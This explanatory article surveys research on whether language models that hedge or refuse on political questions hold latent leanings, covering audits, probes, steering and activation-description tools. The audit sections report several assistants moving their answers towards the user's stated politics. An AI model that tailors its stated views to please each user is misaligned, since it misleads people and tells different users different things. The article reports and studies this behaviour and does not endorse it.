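# Reading latent moral and political leanings from language models that hedge or refuse

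## What is left unsaid when a model hedges or refuses?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. When a user asks one of these assistants whether abortion should be legal, it may decline to answer, or it may set out the arguments on both sides without choosing one. Some researchers have looked for an unstated leaning in the numbers that the model computes while it processes the question and writes its reply. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on millions of political arguments learns a great deal about how liberals and conservatives talk, and that information could show up in the numbers whether or not the model leans towards either side.

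### Four kinds of non-answer

A model can leave "Should abortion be legal?" unanswered in at least four ways. It can refuse ("I can't discuss that"). It can avoid the question by giving related information, such as the date of a court ruling. It can give a balanced answer, the typical hedge, which engages with the question by laying out the case for each side but commits to neither. Or it can claim to hold no view, usually on the ground that it is an AI and has no personal opinions.

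Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, formally define refusal, avoidance and the balanced answer, which they call reasonable pluralism, a term they take from the philosopher John Rawls. A refusal is an empty output. An output counts as avoidance when its distance in meaning from a direct response exceeds a threshold, which has to be chosen by whoever applies the definition. A pluralist output contains all the reasonable viewpoints, though Fisher and colleagues concede that people will disagree about which viewpoints are reasonable. They treat all three as approximations of neutrality because they think true neutrality is impossible. They argue that the middle of the political spectrum is also a political position, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.

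This scheme has no separate category for the claim to hold no view, perhaps because that claim seldom appears alone. When asked about abolishing no-knock police warrants, Meta's Llama 3.3 disclaimed personal opinions and then listed arguments for and against, and its answer was classified as reasonable pluralism. The disclaimer still deserves separate treatment because it is the only one of the four that asserts something about the model, so evidence from inside the model could contradict it. A balanced answer about abortion would still be balanced even if the model leaned heavily to one side.

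To see how often each kind occurs, Fisher and colleagues put 150 political questions, most of them from a dataset of debate topics, to ten models from 2024 and early 2025. Nine of the models gave a balanced answer more than 90 percent of the time. The tenth, DeepSeek's R1, gave a balanced answer 69 percent of the time and took a side outright 21 percent of the time. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash refused to answer any questions, and it did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases. GPT-4o assigned these labels, and two human raters agreed with it 84 percent of the time on average, though they checked only 15 outputs for this task.

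Claude 3.5 Sonnet took no side on any question when the prompt named no party, but when asked for the view of a US Democrat or Republican, it argued from that standpoint every time. The model was therefore able to write committed answers to these questions.

### How often current assistants decline

Newer systems still leave many political questions open. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. In most conversations, a scripted user spent seven turns revealing a randomly assigned opinion. For abortion, there were five levels of opinion, from strongly conservative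 to strongly liberal. The user then asked the test question ("So should abortion be legal?") and pressed twice for a direct answer. In another condition, the user asked the test question without first revealing an opinion. Each combination of system, topic and user identity had 50 conversations, with three answers in each.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers and scored those that took a position. On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The two judges agreed on 94 percent of the labels. They counted an answer as taking a position if the assistant endorsed a view as its own, even a middle one, and as a refusal if the assistant attributed every argument to other people, deflected, or disclaimed personal views. "Refusal" in this audit therefore covers all four kinds of non-answer, and much of it would count as pluralism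 in the scheme of Fisher and colleagues.

In this broad sense of refusal, five of the six systems refused 76 to 100 percent of the time on abortion, while GPT-5.5 refused 7 percent of the time.

| System | Refused, no identity stated | Refused, all conversations | Shift towards the user per step of identity (points on the 0–10 scale) | Committed answers behind the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0.79 | 649 |
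| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 0.30 | 65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0.73 | 122 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 1.53 | 178 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 0.43 | 135 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 100% | none | 0 |

When users stated an identity, this changed both whether an assistant answered and what it answered. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everybody, but its average fell from 8.4 with liberal users to 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. When DeepSeek took a position, it gave permissive answers to every group except strong conservatives, for whom its average was 0.1. The shifts in models other than GPT-5.5 are based on few answers. Timoneda re-scored every refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the pattern, and on abortion only GPT-5.5's shift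 remained.

Refusal depends heavily on the topic and also varies with the format of the question. Every system except Gemma almost always answered on climate change. On pizza, all six moved towards the user's taste, and four refused no more than 6 percent of the time (Gemma refused 27 percent and Mistral 58). Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy rather than a missing capacity. The pizza result supports this insofar as it shows that the assistants can produce opinions on demand. But agreeing with whoever is asking is weak evidence of a settled opinion, and it leaves open whether a model that declines the abortion question has an opinion to withhold.

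Some of the non-answers also leaned slightly to one side. Before the main study, Timoneda hand-scored 700 answers about abortion from a pilot run on an earlier GPT release. The two judges later set aside 555 of these as refusals or as cases on which they disagreed. The hand scores put 347 of the 555 at the midpoint and the other 208 at 6 or 7, slightly towards the permissive side. Part of this lean may come from how Timoneda scored, since the hand scores for committed answers were also about half a point higher than the judges' scores. Gemma never committed to a position in 900 answers to the abortion question, but its replies to strongly liberal users' earlier remarks leaned towards those users' views, scoring up to 7.0 on the same scale, before returning to the middle.

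### Why developers train for neutrality

Much of the motive for hedging or refusing is commercial. Timoneda argues that people can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's own position, while an assistant that agrees with each user tells different people different things and looks manipulative once someone notices. Declining to answer avoids both problems but makes the product less useful. Fisher and colleagues add a moral reason, that neutrality respects users' freedom to make up their own minds, and a practical one, that biased models have shifted people's political opinions in experiments.

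OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document that sets out the company's aims, as its formal framework for model behaviour. According to Timoneda, the December 2025 edition treats political topics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's post about an earlier edition, gives the same two aims, that models should avoid steering users but still give thoughtful answers on politically sensitive subjects. A flat refusal to discuss abortion would not meet the second aim. Anthropic publishes a score for even-handedness, based on asking models to argue opposing positions on paired prompts. xAI's leadership, rather than aiming for the centre, presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too progressive.

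Governments have also begun to set rules on the political content of model outputs. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), an order from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which issues purchasing rules to US federal agencies, requires them to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for language models. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its contracting staff in May. The order lapses in December 2027 unless the Office decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems and does not cover the assistants that private users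 talk to. China's rules for generative AI instead require content to uphold "core socialist values".

The American order concerns what a model writes. Agencies may ask a vendor for the results of bias tests, but Vought advises them to avoid demanding a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders cannot compute what happens inside a model without its weights, so an agency that follows this advice will judge neutrality from text. Outside researchers who want to study a model's internals mostly work on models whose developers have published the weights, as Google does with Gemma and Meta has done with Llama.

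### From a question to a point in space

Every assistant starts as a base model, which the developer trains on a huge collection of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A base model given "Should abortion be legal?" continues the way such text tends to continue, perhaps with a columnist's reply or the next question on an exam paper. In Timoneda's simpler example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" is likely to write "What is the capital of Germany?"

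Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, also called an instruct model. The developer first trains it on questions paired with good answers, which teaches it to reply to questions. Human raters then rank several answers to the same prompt (four to nine in the procedure Timoneda describes). The developer trains a second model to imitate their rankings and adjusts the assistant until its answers score well. If the raters prefer a two-sided reply on abortion to a yes or a no, the assistant will learn to write two-sided replies. It is an empirical question whether this also changes any leaning the base model had or only how the assistant speaks. Developers can also add restraint later, through a standing instruction about political questions or a filter that stops a request before it reaches the model. A refusal produced by such a filter would leave no trace inside the model, because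 the model never processed the question.

When the question does get through, the model splits it into tokens and assigns each token a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer revises every token's list using the lists for earlier tokens, so by the middle of the stack the list for "legal" also carries information about abortion. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. "Yes" and "No" will both have some probability, as will "As", the first word of the usual disclaimer "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

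Two numbers fix a point on a map, and an activation of 4,000 numbers likewise fixes a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, where the same geometry applies. Suppose a researcher runs many speeches by Democrats and many by Republicans through the model and marks the point for each speech. If the points form two separate clouds, the researcher can draw a line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. This line gives a direction along which party varies, and any other activation's position along it is that activation's score. The researcher can therefore measure where "Should abortion be legal?" falls between the two parties, even if the model replies with an even list of pros and cons.

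### What a reading might capture

A score on the Democratic side has three possible explanations. The model may be recognising partisan text, so that if the question is worded more like the way Democrats talk about abortion than the way Republicans do, the activation reflects only that resemblance. The model may instead be predicting how the typical author of such a text, or the user who typed the question, would answer it. Or the model itself may tend to favour a side, which would show in its own verdicts or recommendations if it gave any. Only this last explanation would make the assistant's disclaimer about personal opinions misleading.

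## How is a political leaning read from activations?

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, wanted to tell a centrist Democrat from a left-wing one, as well as Democrats from Republicans. A line drawn from the average Democratic speech to the average Republican one only has to separate the two parties, so they trained probes, simple models that predict a label from activations, on a numerical measure of ideology instead of party. To their knowledge, nobody had looked for a political direction inside a language model before. They used Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, three models from 2023 with about seven billion weights each. These are small and old compared with current assistants, and Kim and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models.

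### A number for each lawmaker

The labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists compute from votes in Congress. A statistical model gives each lawmaker a position, chosen so that the positions predict as well as possible how each lawmaker voted on each bill. Two members' positions end up close if they nearly always vote together and far apart if they rarely do. The model uses no information about what the bills contain. Its first dimension runs from −1 to 1, and political scientists usually interpret it as a line from liberal to conservative. Elizabeth Warren is near the liberal end and Rand Paul near the conservative end, with Joe Manchin and Susan Collins in between.

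A single dimension can summarise legislators' votes well even when it describes their beliefs poorly. According to earlier work cited in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the notes that users attach to misleading posts on X, when polarised parties vote as blocs, one dimension fits the votes even if the legislators differ on several underlying issues. A probe trained on DW-NOMINATE therefore learns a dimension that substantially reflects party discipline.

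Kim and colleagues used the scores of all 552 people with a score for the Congress of 2019 to 2021: 449 in the House, including delegates and replacements, 102 in the Senate, and the president. They chose this Congress because Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022 and so could have included information about its members.

### From a name to a prediction

For each of the 552 politicians, the researchers wrote a prompt that asked for a statement by that person and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". The prompt contained little besides the name, so anything the model computed about the person's politics had to come from its training.

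They recorded activations from the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight, often large for a few tokens and almost zero for the rest, and blends information from them into a short list of numbers. For example, at "that" in "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that", a head might draw mostly on "Warren". The layer then adds the output of all its heads back into the token's main list. Each of the three models has 32 layers with 32 heads per layer, or 1,024 heads in total. The main list has 4,096 numbers, so each of a layer's 32 heads outputs 128.

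Every head got its own probe. If xᵢ is the head's list of 128 numbers for lawmaker i, the probe predicts that lawmaker's score as a weighted sum:

ŷᵢ = θ · xᵢ = θ₁xᵢ₁ + θ₂xᵢ₂ + … + θ₁₂₈xᵢ₁₂₈

Training looks for the coefficients θ that make the following loss as small as possible, where yᵢ is the lawmaker's true DW-NOMINATE score:

L(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first sum grows with the prediction errors. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight. This method is called ridge regression. The penalty helps because each probe had 128 coefficients and only 276 lawmakers to learn from (the other half were used for testing), so a fit without it would pick up chance patterns in that particular group. Kim and colleagues tried seven values of λ and chose 1. Without the penalty, the result for Llama's best head fell from 0.854 to 0.818.

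There is one coefficient in θ for each of the 128 numbers in the head's activation, so θ defines a direction in the same space, and θ · x is the activation's score along that direction. When the label has only two values, such as Democrat and Republican, researchers usually use logistic regression, which converts this score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−θ · x)). *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) uses this method to find a partisan direction in the newer Llama 3.1 8B from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress.

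### How well the probes did

To test a probe, Kim and colleagues fitted it on half of the lawmakers, predicted the scores of the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured success by rank correlation, which compares two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the main results, all as rank correlations.

| Model | Best single head | Best head, shuffled scores | Average of the 32 best heads | News outlets, no retraining | Steering strength and slant of text |
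|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.152 | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.607 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.140 | 0.864 | 0.764 | 0.396 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.156 | 0.885 | 0.720 | 0.381 |

The column of shuffled scores checks for luck, because with 1,024 heads to choose from, some head will appear to predict almost anything. When Kim and colleagues randomly reassigned the DW-NOMINATE scores among the lawmakers and retrained the probes, the correlation dropped to about 0.15. They also replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times between the liberal and the conservative end, and the best heads reached a correlation of only about 0.55. So the probes could not predict every systematic label equally well from the heads.

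Party alone accounts for most of the 0.85 rank correlation. If the parties were the same size, a probe that separated Democrats from Republicans perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.854, it would also need a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. So the probes probably carry some information about who is a moderate, but much less than about who belongs to which party.

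Kim and colleagues also tried small neural networks in place of the linear probes, but these hardly improved the predictions. The best head reached 0.855 in Llama, 0.838 in Mistral and 0.872 in Vicuna. They base their claim that the models represent ideology along a line on this result. Most of the predictive heads were in the middle layers, roughly the 10th to the 20th. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2b, a model from another family.

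### Is it more than a memory of names?

DW-NOMINATE scores are public and were probably in the models' training data, so a probe could be recovering memorised scores. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on lawmakers, unchanged, to 400 American news outlets. The new prompts asked for a statement from a news source and began the answer with "[outlet] reported that". They compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has at least three analysts score each article, including one each from the left, centre and right.

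The predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.720 to 0.798 (an appendix gives a lower figure for Llama, 0.765). DW-NOMINATE scores are based on votes in Congress, so news outlets have none for a model to memorise, and the probes must have found something that politicians and news outlets share. That shared feature could still be reputation. Any large model's training text contains many remarks about the politics of Fox News, and a model can learn from them to place the outlet on the right without leaning right itself.

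The direction is also based on American politics. Kim and colleagues tested the Llama probes on 411 political parties around the world, using left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, which codes party programmes. The correlation between the probes' predictions and these scores was 0.531 overall. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but in some other countries it was weak or even negative. A reading along this direction would mean little for a question such as Catalan independence, one of the topics in Timoneda's audit.

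### An essay that argues both sides

All these prompts named a person, an outlet or a party with known politics. Kim and colleagues next asked the models for essays on policy issues such as immigration and abortion, without naming anyone. After each new token, they multiplied a head's activation by the coefficients its probe had learned from the lawmakers. They coloured each token by the resulting score, blue for liberal and red for conservative.

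Both printed essays come from Mistral-7b-instruct and hedge with "On the one hand" and "On the other hand". In the immigration essay, the score was liberal where supporters argue that immigration "can bring many benefits" and conservative where opponents argue that it causes problems. In the abortion essay, the score was liberal where the text mentions a woman's right to make decisions about her own body and conservative where it describes abortion as the intentional ending of a human life.

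In the test that comes closest to the case of an assistant that will not take sides, the score moved to the conservative side as soon as Mistral's essay turned to the conservative argument. The score followed the perspective presented at that point in the essay. This counts against the simplest interpretation of a probe, which is that it measures the model's own leaning. If Mistral favoured abortion rights, it would presumably do so throughout the essay, even while reporting the opposing case, and a score that measured this would stay roughly constant.

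This is unsurprising given how Kim and colleagues trained the probe. They labelled each prompt with the ideology of the politician whose words the model was about to write. The Rand Paul prompt got Rand Paul's score whatever Llama or Mistral might tend to favour, and no label described the model's own position. Of the three explanations for a score on one side, the essays fit recognition of partisan text or prediction of a speaker. They do not rule out that the model also has a leaning. That leaning might lie along another direction, or shift every token's score by a small constant amount that the large swings between the two arguments would hide.

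Kim and colleagues call this test qualitative. They found similar patterns in many other examples but left a systematic evaluation to later work. The printed essays show scores from only one attention head. The abortion essay also does not stay balanced, since it later calls the right to choose "a fundamental human right".

Averaging over many essays gives only weak evidence of a model's own leaning. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues report averages for 90 essays per model on nine contested topics, with ten wordings of the request and 96 heads. The means were slightly conservative for all three models, at 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama and 0.048 for Vicuna, but they were small compared with the variation from token to token (Mistral's standard deviation was 0.649). Zero on the DW-NOMINATE scale is also a point between the parties in Congress, and a probe that learned the scale from politicians'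 names need not give a score of exactly zero to a perfectly even essay on gun control. When Kim and colleagues rated the text of other, unsteered statements from the same three models, they judged the models to be somewhat liberal.

### Pushing an activation along the line

Those ratings come from the steering experiment. While a model was writing, Kim and colleagues shifted the activation of the most predictive heads along the direction that each probe had found:

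x′ = x + α σ θ

Here σ is the typical spread of the head's activations and α sets the strength of the push, with negative values for liberal and positive values for conservative. The models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, each beginning "Regarding [issue], I believe that", and GPT-4o rated their slant on a seven-point scale. Ten people of mixed politics also rated 21 of the texts, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

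Stronger pushes produced more slanted text, with correlations of 0.381 to 0.607 across the three models. On same-sex marriage, the unsteered Llama wrote that everyone should have the right to marry the person they love. Under a conservative push of 20, it wrote that marriage should be defined as between a man and a woman. Such examples help show which way the text moved, because the rating prompt in the paper's appendix numbers the scale in the opposite direction from the results. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion. It also appeared, with a correlation of about 0.47, for a nuclear energy law and the 2023 car workers' strike. Both happened after Llama's training text ends, so the direction does more than retrieve opinions from that text. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40 percent of the texts were coherent.

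The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. In Llama, steering the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering the later layers had no effect (−0.022). Some of the later heads still predicted ideology nearly as well as the best ones (a head in layer 26 reached 0.84), so high accuracy does not show that a model uses the information when it writes. Where steering works, it shows that the direction helps determine whose voice the text takes on, but a model that can be steered into a conservative voice may not have had a liberal opinion beforehand.

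### More than one left and right

A single line has trouble with anyone whose views do not come as the usual package. France's National Front, which most people would place on the far right, has supported economic policies associated with the left. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, use this example to argue for several directions in place of one. They borrowed four dimensions from an online political quiz and collected about 10,000 statements on 17 topics:

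| Dimension | Left-leaning pole | Right-leaning pole | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

For each dimension, Hu and colleagues computed a direction in three ways, in eight models with one to eight billion weights. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the right-leaning statements from that of the left-leaning ones. The second finds the line along which the activations vary most, without using the labels to fit it, and the third is logistic regression. Logistic regression classified new statements best, with average accuracies of 92 to 96 percent. The difference of averages reached 64 to 92 percent, and the line of greatest variation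 reached 50 to 84 percent, where guessing would give 50.

The dimensions overlapped in the early layers and became more distinct in later ones. In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality had a correlation of 0.85 with the one for state authority, although the first counts as left-wing and the second as right-wing. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. When Hu and colleagues tested the probes on statements from political questionnaires, which differed from the training data, the separate probes kept their accuracy, while a probe trained on a single left–right scale became less accurate. An analyst who uses only the left–right probe may therefore mistake a view about authority for a view about taxes.

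Hu and colleagues' probe learns to recognise whether a statement is left-wing or right-wing, because each label belongs to the statement that the model was reading. They describe their method as detecting the model's internal political opinion, but one of their own checks fits the narrower description. They added several phrases around the statements, and the one that improved accuracy most was "The leaning is", which cues the model to classify the text.

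*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examines Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on globalisation and the economy. In both models, left, centre and right texts fall roughly in order along one direction. The centrist texts also form a dense band at right angles to this direction, which the paper attributes to uncertainty near the midpoint. If a hedged answer scores in the middle, its position along this direction would not show whether it resembles a centrist opinion or a text with no clear opinion.

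### The probabilities of withheld answer words

A researcher can also skip the probe and read the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" before it wrote something else. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), researchers discard every other first token, including the "As" of a disclaimer, and keep the balance between those two:

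P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "Yes" has a probability of 2 percent and "No" has a probability of 1 percent, the reading is 67 percent yes, even though the model would give some other response 97 percent of the time. That study used commonsense statements, but others have applied similar readings to contested ones. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses a model's answer probabilities to place it on the Political Compass, an online test with 62 propositions and two axes. Only 18 of the propositions affect the economic axis. Changing the answer to one of these from one extreme to the other moves the result by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a proposition on the social axis. A few unreliable probabilities can therefore shift a model's economic position noticeably.

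Such probabilities are questionable in models that refuse. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruct models 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys and compared the most probable answer letter with the answer the model then wrote. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the two differed up to 66.2 percent of the time, and the model refused as often as 51.4 percent of the time. Refusals caused much of the mismatch but not all of it. In the larger Llama 2 70B, the mismatch was as low as 13.3 percent. Shuffling the options changed the letters more than the written answers in five of the six models. When an example in the prompt happened to end in "Answer: C", C became the most probable letter about 85 percent of the time in the 70B model. These are old models, and newer ones may follow the answer format better, but a refused question still leaves no written answer to check the letter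 against.

Researchers can also read a leaning before the last layer. They take an activation from a middle layer, apply the model's final conversion into word probabilities, and list the most probable words. Hu and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B and the statement that governments should tax the rich more to provide for the poor. Without steering, the model leaned towards "positive". When they steered it to the political right, "negative" was the top word until the last two layers, where "subject" replaced it, apparently as the start of a reply that the question is subjective. They conclude that a model's expressed opinions need not match its internal intentions, but "negative" appeared because they had steered the model towards it. This example, based on one statement, shows that late layers can replace a word that takes a side with a non-answer. It doesn't show whether the same happens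 to views the model reaches without steering.

### Turning activations into sentences

The newest tools describe an activation in English. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) covers oracles for four models, among them Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, trained on about a million examples. A researcher could give an oracle the activations from "Should abortion be legal?" and ask which answer the model favours, but the reply would be hard to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. On abortion, it could then supply a likely opinion from its own training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle's answers come with no indication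 of confidence, and cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

A natural language autoencoder works without questions. One language model turns the activation into an English description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), this method has produced readable and informative descriptions for three Claude models, but some descriptions make false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training did not make this rarer. A description can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an experiment with a related tool whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates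 95.7 percent of the time, while linear probes still classified the same activations better.

It is unclear whether anyone has tried either tool on contested opinion questions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a similar purpose. It tests whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations reveal knowledge that the model cannot or will not state. One task is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. Researchers can check that answer against a record of who wrote each essay, but no comparable record exists for a model's view of abortion.

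## What do the readings show when a model gives a balanced answer?

For some models, researchers can compare a version that hedges with the version it came from. Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B as both a base model and an instruct model. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave both the same unfinished sentences, including "Abortion access in America should be". The base model completed this one with the claim that access should be a right and not a privilege. The instruct model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and began to summarise the arguments.

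Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, also scored each prompt along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. The instruct model's scores were almost all on the Republican side, although she found no partisan stance in anything it wrote. She concludes that post-training left the partisan structure inside the model but stopped it from affecting what the model writes. There is good evidence that the structure remains, but much weaker evidence that it no longer affects the model's writing.

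### A direction fitted to tweets

The direction comes from Tam's earlier study of the instruct model, *The Amplifying Mirror*. She took 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, and recorded the activation of each tweet's last token at all 32 layers. At each layer, she trained a logistic regression to predict the author's party.

Tam measured the probe's performance by its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In the first five layers, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. She chose layer 18 for her experiments because party was already easy to read there and the remaining layers could still turn a change in the activation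 into different text. At layer 18, the probe's AUC was 0.935 on tweets outside its training set.

Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave a much worse direction, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. There is also a more ordinary explanation. Tweets differ in topic, length and tone as well as in party, and the line between the two averages may run along one of these other differences, where tweets from the same party are already widely scattered. If the two clouds of points have the same shape, the direction that separates them best is

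ω ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_R − μ_D)

where μ_R and μ_D are the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers in an activation vary together within a party. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of anything that varies a lot for other reasons, and logistic regression learns a similar correction from the data. One direction can therefore separate the parties well even if the difference of averages does not. But the correction depends on how tweets vary, so it may not suit other kinds of text.

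A tweet's score is s = h · ω, where h is its activation and ω holds the probe's coefficients. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, a gap of 1.94 standard deviations. If the scores in each party follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 83 percent of tweets correctly. When Tam asked the instruct model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. *The Amplifying Mirror* concludes from this comparison that the model encodes more partisan information than it reports, though this information is about who wrote a text. Part of the difference in accuracy may arise because the probe was trained on many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model had to judge from a single tweet.

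### The same sentences before and after post-training

For the comparison with the base model, Tam wrote 84 open-ended prompts about contested issues, historical events such as the Vietnam War, scientific topics such as evolution, and everyday matters such as the best way to cook a steak. She gave each prompt to both models and projected the activation at layer 18 onto the direction from the tweets.

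| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Typical text on political prompts | Takes a side, which varies by prompt | Describes the topic or lists perspectives |

The base model's highest score was for "The Heritage Foundation promotes", a sentence about a conservative think tank, which it continued in the Foundation's own voice by praising free enterprise and limited government. Its lowest was for "The ACLU fights for", about a civil liberties organisation, which it continued as "we" on behalf of the ACLU. It called Medicare for All a disaster for the American people and Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. These continuations express no single political position, as one would expect from a model that predicts how the likely author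 of each sentence would continue it.

After post-training, the model described the Heritage Foundation as "a conservative think tank based in the United States" and followed this with a numbered list of its positions. It described Medicare for All neutrally, as a proposed reform. On the steak prompt, both models gave similar advice and had nearly the same score.

The range of scores shrank by a factor of more than four. A range depends on only two prompts, and one of them, the Heritage prompt, was an outlier almost five standard deviations above the base model's mean. But even without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20 instead of 0.235, still nearly three times the instruct model's. Although the scores narrowed, their average moved away from zero, slightly further to the Republican side.

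It is less clear that the narrowing is related to politics. In a footnote, Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan, because she fitted the probe to the instruct model's activations. Post-training changes what the model computes at layer 18, so the probe may measure something else in the base model. The base model's text for the Heritage, ACLU and abortion prompts matches the sign of their scores, and Tam describes the correlation as apparently strong, but establishing it would require a probe trained on the base model.

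Another useful check would be to measure the spread along random directions. If the base model's activations also vary about three times as much along most of these directions, because its text varies more in every respect, then the narrowing along the party direction is only one instance of a general change.

### Why neutral text received a Republican score

The instruct model's scores are unlikely to measure its views on any of the subjects, because almost every prompt had a positive (Republican) score in a set that included evolution and cooking. The mean score was 0.169, more than twice the average for Republican tweets. If that score did reflect the model's views, it would place the model to the right of about four in five of those tweets (again assuming a bell curve).

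To find out what the 0.169 consisted of, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. She trained it on the congressional tweets. The dictionary has 32,768 features, each with its own direction, and the network keeps only the 64 that respond most strongly to a given activation. The activation is then approximately

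h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, d₁ is the direction of one feature and z₁ is how strongly that feature responds. Multiplying each term by ω shows how much it adds to the score. Averaged over the 84 prompts, the result was:

| Part of the score | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.013 | 8% |
| Total | 0.169 | 100% |

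The constant is the same for every prompt, so it cannot reflect what the model computes about abortion or any other topic. Tam's explanation that the constant is where congressional tweets fall along the party direction cannot be quite right, because the average of all the tweets must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080, and the constant is 0.114. It is more likely a starting point that the autoencoder learned during training and its features then correct, in which case it has no political meaning of its own.

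It also cannot explain the difference between the two models, because the autoencoder adds 0.114 to both models' scores. The rise in the mean from 0.101 to 0.169 must come from the features and the error.

The features contribute a net 0.041 because two larger amounts nearly cancel. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push towards the Republican side, by 0.232 in total, and about 30 push towards the Democratic side, by 0.191. One feature, number 32143 in the dictionary, contributes about 0.03, which Tam reports as 79.4 percent of the features' total. That percentage makes the feature seem more decisive than it is, because it is a share of the net contribution. The feature accounts for about 14 percent of the Republican push and a fifth of the full score.

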